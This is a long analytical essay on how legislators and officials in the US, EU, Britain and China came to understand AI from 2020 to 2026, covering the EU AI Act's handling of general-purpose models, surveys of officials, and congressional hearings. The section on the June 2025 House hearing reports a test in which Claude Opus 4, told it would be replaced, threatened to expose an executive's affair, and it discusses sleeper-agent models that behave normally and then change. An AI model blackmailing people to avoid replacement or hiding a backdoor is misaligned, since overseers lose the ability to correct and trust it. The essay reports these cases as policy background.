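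In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran a field experiment that bears on whether officials would have noticed AI-written letters in their own inboxes. As they explained in an article for Brookings, they had undergraduates write letters from the left and from the right on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They then trained GPT-3 on the students' letters and had it write its own. Half of the letters they sent came from students and half from GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. *There Probably Needs to Be a Law* (Erickson, 2023) gives the totals as 32,398 messages to 7,132 state legislators, though it wrongly describes all the letters as machine-written.

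Legislators' offices left most letters of both kinds unanswered, and they replied to GPT-3's only about two percentage points less often than to the students'. Reply rates were similar on guns and health, higher for GPT-3 on education, and higher for the students on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Kreps and Kriner count three issues with no difference, so the gap on education was presumably too small to distinguish from chance. The overall gap was probably not due to chance, since each group had about 16,000 letters.

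The headline "can't tell the difference" overstates what the experiment tested. Nobody asked the offices whether a person or a machine had written the letters. Aides may have replied to letters they suspected were machine-written, or ignored letters simply because they were weak. OpenAI was also limiting GPT-3 to approved users at the time, so legislative staff had little reason to suspect its use. One office, puzzled that a "Rebecca" claimed to be a single father, replied that it knew several people whose names could be male or female.

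The experiment shows that a machine could write to legislators in bulk and get almost as many answers as people did. Legislators could not have learned this from the experiment in 2020, because Kreps and Kriner did not publish the results until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out.

### How the EU's draft law sorted AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten months after GPT-3 came out. It modelled the law on European product-safety rules, under which a manufacturer must show that a product is safe for its intended use before selling it. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It set strict rules for "high-risk" systems, required some others, including chatbots, to disclose that they were AI, and added no requirements for the rest.

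Whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose, which the proposal defined as the use the provider specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system was high-risk if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose appeared on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the design and allow for human oversight.

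Software that ranks job applicants fits easily into this scheme. Its maker sells it for recruitment, which is on the list. The maker can also carry out the duties, because it designed the system and chose the data.

GPT-3 was much harder to classify because OpenAI offered it for producing text of almost any kind. A customer could use it to rank applicants, tutor children or write advertisements, but OpenAI would have had almost no duties under the proposal because it had not specified any of the listed purposes. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 and sold it would have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for training data it had never seen and for faults in a model it could not alter.

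### The repairs

EU legislators spent the next three years changing this. The table counts calendar months from June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to its first outside customers.

| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose models | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules | 10 |
| November 2021 | First Council draft to name them | Outside the law unless someone gave them a regulated use | 17 |
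| May 2022 | New Council draft | Some high-risk duties if they could serve high-risk uses | 23 |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Kept this approach; left the details to a later Commission act | 30 |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on the model itself, whatever its use | 36 |
| August 2024 | Final law in force | Duties for all such models, and more for the most powerful | 50 |
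| August 2025 | Duties begin | Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data | 62 |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins | The Commission can fine providers | 74 |

The Council's text was written before ChatGPT appeared, although ministers adopted it six days afterwards, on 6 December 2022. It is dated 25 November, and the important change had come in May. Under the text, a provider could escape the duties by stating in its instructions that customers must not use the system for anything high-risk, unless the provider had good reason to think they would. Parliament's position, seven months after ChatGPT, was the first to regulate the model regardless of use.

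In the final law, legislators added a test based on computing power. They presumed that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and its training used 300 billion tokens, so *C* is about 3.15 × 10²³. The threshold is roughly 32 times higher. GPT-3, the model that first exposed the gap in the proposal, would therefore have had only the basic duties. Legislators had set the threshold with GPT-4 and its successors in mind.

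The EU later delayed the law's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm Cooley records that they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards they needed before they had to comply. The amendments keep the law's basic approach of sorting systems by risk, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*.

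The duties on general-purpose models kept their original schedule, according to the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement. The Commission had not thought to propose the general-purpose duties in 2021, yet they will have applied for 28 months before the rules for recruitment software, which it did propose that year, take effect. The recruitment rules will have taken 80 months to go from proposal to application, even though officials already knew about such software when they proposed them. The length of the response lag is therefore a poor guide to how well officials understand a technology.

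### Was it ignorance?

A good argument for regulating AI by use is that the harm a model does depends on what people do with it. The same software can write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant. Etzioni advised Congress to regulate by use in 2018, and Hurd, Kelly and the Lords committee reached similar conclusions. On this view, the Commission deliberately left out general-purpose models because a model without a use has not yet harmed anyone.

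The drafting record partly supports this. In a recital (a non-binding explanatory passage) to its April 2021 proposal, the Commission asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" to cooperate "as appropriate" with the firms that built on them, so the drafters knew that some companies built products on other companies' models. The Council's November 2021 draft explicitly excluded general-purpose systems from the law and made whoever gave them a regulated use responsible. OpenAI privately made a similar case to EU officials in a September 2022 paper, which *Time* magazine later published. The company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

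Officials could know what general-purpose models did and still prefer to regulate AI by use. The best evidence comes from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, when governments were well aware of such models. France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for them, arguing that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany also had their own young companies building such models.

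The April 2021 text is harder to defend as a considered choice about models like GPT-3. Its drafters thought of a pre-trained model as a component, like software tools or data. That was reasonable when the model did a small part of a product's work, but GPT-3 did most of the work in products built on it. A drafter who had considered this and still wanted to regulate by use would have had to explain how the small firm could get the information it needed from OpenAI. A request to cooperate "as appropriate" did not explain how. The Council reversed its exclusion within six months, before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that officials were still working out a problem the Commission had missed.

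The Commission deliberately chose to regulate AI by use, but it underestimated how much a single model would come to matter. November 2021 is a better date for when officials recognized this than Parliament's vote in June 2023, because the Council's drafters had by then named these systems and had to decide who should be responsible for them. Most of the delay was therefore response lag, and governments spent much of it disagreeing about policy when the facts were already available to them.

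## ChatGPT and 2023: what changed in officials' beliefs and what did not

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model descended from GPT-3, which outside developers had been using for two and a half years, so the release expanded access to AI more than it expanded what AI could do. Officials were among those who tried it. When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the new systems in May 2023, its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

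Bill counts show that US legislators paid more attention to AI in 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites counts of 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14. It is harder to tell whether officials also came to understand AI better.

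### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best before-and-after evidence is a survey by Hatz and colleagues. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls American officials, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It asked the same questions of 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
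| Government should regulate AI: all | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

These changes are too large to be sampling noise. With about 500 people in each wave, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than six points. A shift in party balance did not cause the rise in support for regulation either, because the 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans than the 2022 one, which should have lowered support.

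The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. The two waves questioned different people, so they do not reveal which officials changed their minds, and those who agreed to answer in 2023 may have differed from those who agreed in 2022. The survey also had no comparison group of officials who had not heard of ChatGPT. Much else happened between the waves, including the release of GPT-4 and popular image generators, and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. On 30 May 2023, during the second wave, the heads of the leading labs signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. With only two dates, the survey also cannot show whether support was already rising before ChatGPT came out.

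Officials also answered questions about 17 effects AI might have between 2025 and 2050, in areas such as jobs, surveillance and mental health. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the answers about any of these effects and concluded that officials' expectations had stayed stable. I put less weight on that conclusion than on the table.

 

The result depends on how the analysis treats "don't know" answers. Hatz and colleagues counted them as neutral in their main analysis. When they instead estimated how those respondents would have answered, the 2023 officials were significantly more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. Each official saw only ten of the 17 questions, which made a real change harder to detect. Even in the main analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 17 questions moved in the pessimistic direction. Officials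 probably became more pessimistic about particular effects, though less sharply than about the century as a whole.

Across both survey waves, 52% of officials (54% elsewhere in the paper) did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while 30% did. Most thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, although Boston and Santa Cruz County had already adopted policies on their own use of AI. No question covered what AI systems could do, so the rise in support for regulation is not evidence that officials knew more about them.

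### British MPs in May 2023

Members of Parliament felt no better informed. *MP survey 2023* (2023), by Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy, reports a YouGov poll of 108 MPs taken from 3 to 31 May. The sample was representative of the House of Commons. Only 23% of the MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, though the sample is small, so the true figure could be seven or eight points higher or lower. 44% were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, while 27% were more pessimistic. Close to half thought AI was developing too fast, according to Verdict.

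That spring, ministers had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. The poll also found that only 6% of MPs thought those regulators had the expertise for it, while 69% thought they did not, DIGIT reported. Conservative MPs, whose party had written the policy, were about as doubtful as Labour MPs.

Later in 2023, Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reported that about 57% of MPs were comfortable with AI that filters spam and fraudulent email, while 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. These results almost certainly come from the May poll rather than a new one, because the sample size and the figures for optimism match. Appraise does not appear to have published a later wave, so there is no trend among MPs to compare with the American one. The 23% figure measures confidence, and an MP who admitted to not understanding AI's implications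 may have known more about it than a colleague who claimed to.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law heard from three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and well-known critic of deep learning. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) gives the whole exchange. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had dined with dozens of members of Congress the night before the hearing, and that several told CNBC they were impressed.

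The senators understood fairly accurately what current systems could do, partly because they or their staff had used them. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the chair, opened by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii had received a machine-written speech on abortion that she thought "really good". Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place and getting one that sent voters to a made-up address. Blumenthal and Chris Coons of Delaware both warned that chatbots state falsehoods with confidence.

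The senators' understanding still had gaps. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target, a possibility the Pentagon had been regulating since 2012. Blumenthal was impressed by the "apparent reasoning" in ChatGPT's account of why it had chosen his themes, but a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation of its output even when the explanation is false.

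Senators compared AI to social media more than to anything else. Nine of the 13 who spoke did so, usually with regret that Congress had let the platforms grow without rules. The comparison led them to focus on harms that social media had already caused, such as election misinformation, lost privacy and damage to children. The same priorities appear in the headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Altman objected that a chatbot differs from social media because it is a tool one person uses to produce content, and that it needs a different response.

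Other comparisons implied other policies. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Graham compared it to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and Cory Booker of New Jersey compared it to cars, which several federal agencies regulate. Only Blumenthal's comparison with mobile phones was about the pace of improvement. He predicted that in a decade people would look back on GPT-4 the way they now look back on the first clunky cell phones. In the two and a half years after the hearing, the leading model's time horizon grew about 90-fold.

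Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, as the EU's draft law did. Hirono made the hearing's best point about the technology itself when she replied that the same tool could write a funny joke or help commit election fraud, so looking at uses would probably not be enough. The European Commission had missed this problem when it drafted its law in 2021.

### What the senators asked about the future

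Few of the questions were about AI's future capabilities. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. When pressed, Altman said the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many different ways. John Kennedy of Louisiana came closer to the subject when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to say which rules they would write. He did not ask how likely that was or when it might become possible.

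Senators asked for a date only once, when Blumenthal asked how soon self-aware, self-learning AI would be practical. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, and that much greater self-improvement could come in two years or in twenty. Earlier, he had suggested 50 years for AGI, while Altman thought much more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. The surveyed researchers' even-odds date of 2047 fell between those two estimates. The range senators heard was only slightly more useful than the one Greg Brockman had given their colleagues in 2016.

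Altman told Hirono that a licensing agency was unnecessary for what models could do at the time, and that the reason to create one was the approach of AGI. Most senators who supported an agency, however, wanted it for the harms they already knew about. Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*). OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, but it released several more capable models in the meantime.

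The senators' largest omission was AI agents. Marcus brought up AutoGPT, open-source software that let GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps, write code and use the internet. He called it frightening, but no senator asked about it. Altman told Kennedy that models should have to pass a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and Kennedy responded by asking whether Altman would like to run the agency. AutoGPT worked badly in 2023, so it was reasonable for senators to find chatbots more pressing, but two years later the leading labs were selling agents.

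### The Senate Intelligence Committee in September

Four months later, the Senate Intelligence Committee heard from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and two scholars of security and technology, Jeffrey Ding and Benjamin Jensen. A second *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows the focus shifting from consumers, the subject of the first hearing, to foreign rivals. Mark Warner of Virginia, the chair, noted that the intelligence agencies had used language models and computer vision long before the public had heard of them. He worried that American companies were publishing powerful models that foreign governments could adapt for spying and war. He also asked whether systems that invent facts were fit for intelligence work.

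Marco Rubio of Florida, the committee's senior Republican, looked further ahead than most of the senators had in May. He asked whether the United States could safely limit its own machines in a war against an enemy with an "AI general". He also expected AI to reach professions that education had so far protected from automation, and worried that an authoritarian government might start a war on the advice of a flawed system. That last risk already exists with current AI if a government trusts it too much.

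Ding advised the committee to "keep calm and avoid over-hyping China's AI capabilities". ChatGPT was still beating Chinese models on tests in Chinese, and Ding counted 29 Chinese universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, against 159 American ones. Ding argued that China could make discoveries but was slow to spread them through its economy.

Warner was unusually frank about how well he understood AI. He said that on most subjects he learned roughly in proportion to the time he spent, but with AI he sometimes got "more confounded". The previous November, he said, it had seemed that only the richest companies or countries could afford the computing power and data needed to compete. Since then, Meta had released its LLaMA models, and people were building variations for "pennies on the dollar". Both observations were correct, and Warner was confused because he had followed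 the subject closely enough to notice the change. Adapting a published model had become cheap, but training one of the most capable models from scratch kept getting more expensive.

### What the official texts of 2023 assumed

Governments wrote more about future AI capability than senators had asked about. Britain moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, partly to give the country models of its own. Appraise quotes its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, as saying when he took the job in June that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and turned it towards safety. The taskforce rested on the assumption that nobody, including the developers, fully knew what the newest models could do, so the state needed people who could test them.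 It became the AI Safety Institute in November.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Much of it dealt with AI already in use, and covered discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and the government's own systems. For future models, it required companies to tell the government when they trained one using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. That threshold is about 300 times the computing power used to train GPT-3, and probably more than any company had yet used. The concern was models that could help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

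The threshold treated computing power as a stand-in for ability. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked in May how a law should define what it regulates, Altman had called a computing threshold the easiest method, but said he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents. The order used computing power as a temporary trigger while officials worked out something better. By public estimates, the first models to exceed the threshold came out in early 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked the order. By then developers were also improving models by having them reason for longer before answering, and a threshold for training does not count that computation.

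On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit hosted by Britain. The signatories agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also wrote that these models' abilities were not fully understood and were hard to predict. They gave no date for any future ability and accepted no binding limits. A few days earlier, Sunak had said that losing control of superintelligence was an unlikely and extreme case, and that people need not lose sleep over it.

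The assumption in these texts was that the next models might be dangerous in ways nobody could foresee, not that AGI was near. By late 2023, governments no longer relied on general AI being decades away, as the White House had in 2016, and several were preparing to test models themselves.

### Did knowledge grow?

Officials clearly paid more attention to AI in 2023 and worried about it more. Many also learned one important thing, that a single model could do many different jobs. If Congress recognized this when Hirono objected to regulating by use, its beliefs lagged GPT-3 by about three years, compared with 17 months for the drafters in the EU Council. Some members of Congress surely understood it sooner, but the hearings before ChatGPT show little sign of it.

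There is much less evidence that officials learned how fast AI was improving. They were not asked about this in the surveys, and senators hardly asked the witnesses about it at the May hearing. Senator Kennedy began his questions by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, and nobody disputed it.

Expertise grew fastest in the few offices that hired for it. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the British department responsible for AI employed one full-time researcher with experience of frontier models, and that researcher had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had a combined 50 years of such experience.

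## 2024 to spring 2026: competition with China, and a minority that expected AGI

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models did much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming. They also made better agents, because an agent has to plan several steps ahead and notice its own mistakes. By early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were offering agents that could operate a web browser or a computer. The longest 50% time horizon rose from five or six minutes in May 2024 to more than five hours in November 2025. During those eighteen months, policymakers in Washington began to talk less about making AI safe and more about beating China.

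### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

Four senators led by Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, published a 31-page plan for AI legislation on 15 May 2024. Their preparation included the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI and nine forums in the autumn of 2023 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The four, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, said more than 150 experts took part in the forums.

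The senators wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation, a figure they took from the NSCAI. They had heard proposals to regulate models by computing power or by use, but favoured rules based on a system's capabilities, with proxies where tests could not yet measure these directly. That approach suited general-purpose models better than the EU's original scheme did. But the senators left committees to write the rules, and IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI Working Group Releases Roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

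The senators acknowledged a "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about AGI and noted disagreement over its definition. They asked committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then work out a policy. They also wanted the intelligence agencies to continue "long-term monitoring" of foreign work on it. This approach was reasonable when the surveyed researchers put the even-odds date at 2047, and it went further than the White House had in 2016. The roadmap fell short on the nearer future. The senators expected general-purpose systems to displace some workers, but the roadmap contains nothing about AI agents, which companies began to sell within a year.

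### DeepSeek's release in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

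Officials could have learned from R1 that a Chinese lab was only months behind the American leaders. They could also have learned that AI in general was likely to improve quickly, because developers now had a fairly cheap, openly described way to make models reason better. In public, officials talked almost entirely about China. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, members describe DeepSeek as a product of copied American technology, a security risk and a propaganda tool. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified, called it "our Sputnik moment", the phrase Kai-Fu Lee had used for AlphaGo's effect on China.

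Some of the technical discussion was also confused. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted DeepSeek's privacy policy to show that it stored users' data in China, and argued for a bill to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. The data warning was right about the app, but people who download the model and run it on their own computers send DeepSeek nothing. In that case the remaining danger is hidden behaviour in the model, which another member, Neal Dunn of Florida, asked about.

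### Paris, the Action Plan and the fight over state laws

Governments met in Paris in February 2025 for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance told them that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them. The closing statement was mostly about access, inclusion and sustainability. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, and Britain said the statement did not adequately address national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Governments in Paris mostly discussed AI as an economic technology, whereas at Bletchley they had started from the possibility that the next models would be dangerous in unforeseen ways. The testing institutes continued their work.

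The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with some 90 measures, chiefly to speed up the building of data centres, remove regulations and sell American AI abroad. The officials who wrote it expected AI to become very powerful soon and bring about a new industrial revolution, but they assumed it would remain a tool and set no date for AGI. They were more specific about near-term dangers. They thought the most capable models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and wanted a Commerce Department centre to test for this. They also acknowledged that developers poorly understood how their own models worked.

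House Republicans had meanwhile tried to suspend most state AI laws for ten years. Jay Obernolte of California, who had co-led a House task force on AI, complained that state legislatures were considering over a thousand AI bills, according to *Proposed Ban on State Regulation of AI Proving Unpopular*. He saw the suspension as a way to give Congress time to decide what to do, IAPP's *A View from DC* reported. The House passed the suspension by a single vote in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

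A ten-year suspension makes sense only if Congress can write any new rules for AI before they are needed. Some supporters thought AI was moving very fast and that state laws would therefore cost the country its lead. But they were relying on Congress, which had taken a year to produce a roadmap. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out at the June hearing that Congress was only then "waking up" to the dangers of social media, 20 years after its invention.

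The dispute continued into 2026. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a proposed federal framework, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). A month later, Axios reported that agencies had missed three deadlines in the order.

### The House hearing of 25 June 2025

The June hearing was about competition with China, and members spent most of it on chips, energy and theft. The witnesses were Beall, who had become a lobbyist at the AI Policy Network; Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic; and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist. Five of the 14 members who spoke raised AGI, superintelligence or AI systems that evade human control. The table shows where each of the five seems to have got the idea.

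| Member | What the member raised | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat, Illinois) | AGI as a "rogue AI army", with a clip from *The Matrix*; a planned bill to make AGI obey human laws | Own opening statement, before any witness spoke |
| Neal Dunn (Republican, Florida) | Whether AI could turn on its users, or behave well for six months and then change | Anthropic's experiments, partly through Clark's newsletter |
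| Ritchie Torres (Democrat, New York) | A "race for artificial superintelligence" | Beall had just described such a race, in a different sense |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat, Hawaii) | Whether China or Russia might "lose control over their own advanced systems" | Cited Beall's testimony |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | That AI would "soon have the capability to conduct its own research and development" | No witness had spoken of it |

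Krishnamoorthi and Moran provide the best evidence of what members already believed. Moran correctly explained that engineers do not write a modern AI system's rules one by one, and asked how the United States could use automated research while denying it to China. Clark answered that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. Beall called a system that can build its successors "the very clear red line", and Moran agreed.

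The blackmail came from a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use. Dunn asked whether to be worried, and Clark said no, because American companies study these problems and publish the results. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said it could. He added that such "sleeper agents" are very hard to find, and that checking one model for them would take an Anthropic team about a month. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better.

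Torres changed the meaning of Beall's argument. Beall had told members that the United States was in a race with China for commercial and military advantage, and that a separate race toward superintelligence set "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. Torres instead described a contest that the first country to reach superintelligence would win, like the race for the atomic bomb. If the main danger is that China gets there first, the United States should hurry, but if it is that nobody can control the result, hurrying makes things worse. Tokuda understood the second danger and asked whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", might create an independent AI that the world would have to deal with. Time had run out, so the witnesses were to answer in writing.

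Clark told members that "powerful AI", which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a data center", could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He repeated the forecast twice, and nobody asked what it was based on. The best models at the time had a time horizon of roughly one and a half to two hours. By December 2026 the time horizon was about a week, so Clark was right to expect very rapid progress. It is more doubtful that the models amount to a country of geniuses, since none that Epoch AI tested met its standard for employees.

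Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* credited the members with awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". That seems fair for this committee, since the May 2023 Senate hearing produced no comparable exchange on automated research. But these were members of a committee on China who had chosen to attend, and two of the three witnesses expected or feared AGI soon. Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of the members. It is hard to know how much of this awareness lasted after the hearing.

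### How many members of Congress took AGI seriously

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong on 16 January 2026, tried to cover every member of Congress. The pseudonymous writer, zroe1, used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. zroe1 then used another, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about risks to humanity as a whole, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. About 20 members, under 4% of Congress, appeared to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes for 151 members.

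Members of Congress who took AGI seriously came from both parties. Those most worried about human extinction were mainly Democrats, and the most conservative members were the most likely to care only about China. Three of the members most concerned about safety had technical training: Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s; Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree; and Don Beyer, who at 75 was studying for a master's in machine learning.

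The figure of 20 is only a rough guide. zroe1 spot-checked the scores and found them reasonable but noisy, and the threshold was loose. Eric Burlison of Missouri made the list for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, a view that someone who thought AGI impossible could also hold. About a third of those listed seemed to worry only about losing to China. The list also omits Torres, who had told the June hearing that superintelligence would decide which country dominates the century. And because the models could find only public statements, the 151 may include members who had thought hard about AI but said nothing.

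Public statements can mislead even when a person reads them. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published in mid-2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by whether they were positive or critical about AI, then asked them to check the result. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected. NOTUS found a much sharper party split than zroe1 had, with nearly 70% of Republicans positive and nearly 60% of Democrats critical. Both findings can be true, because members can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about whether to regulate it.

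### What Chinese leaders said

At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", and Mahnken said he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. Public statements by Chinese leaders don't strongly support either claim.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so the text does not show that leaders expected human-level machines. In April 2025, two months before Mahnken spoke, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

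Chinese policy concentrated on putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Leaders evidently expected agents to be useful soon, but a government could expect that of ordinary software while thinking AGI was decades away. At the hearing, Beall cited an older piece of evidence, a book on machine learning that was on the shelf behind Xi during a New Year address in 2018. It shows at most that Xi wanted to appear interested in AI.

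### British ministers on AGI

British ministers were more willing than American officials to discuss AGI as something the state should prepare for. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written answer of 21 January from Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the technology department. Narayan wrote that despite "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI, the government must take the possibility seriously and was preparing for "very rapid AI progress". The AI Security Institute's task was to gather evidence on the risks, including loss of control.

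The House of Lords discussed superintelligence on 3 February (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger, who had asked the question, thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was expected within "the next couple of years". Her version turned a minority view into a general expectation and gave an earlier date. A few minutes later Lord Ranger said most experts predicted AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Leong corrected neither of them, though Ranger was much closer to the surveyed researchers' date of 2047.

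Lord Tarassenko noted that the second *International AI Safety Report*, published that day, had found that AI was improving faster than expected. He proposed an expert commission on superintelligence. Leong replied that the AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests in the past couple of months for dangers such as self-replication and deception. The government's position on regulation had hardly changed since 2023. It still relied mainly on existing regulators and would legislate "where necessary".

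### Did officials expect too much?

Some critics thought policymakers had already gone too far. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argued that officials were adopting the AI companies' goals along with their forecasts. AGI has no agreed definition, so companies can present almost any new product as a step toward it. Governments may also put off hard decisions in the hope that AGI will make them unnecessary, as when people defend AI's energy use by saying AI will solve climate change. Salvaggio wanted officials to fund specific, well-defined tools instead.

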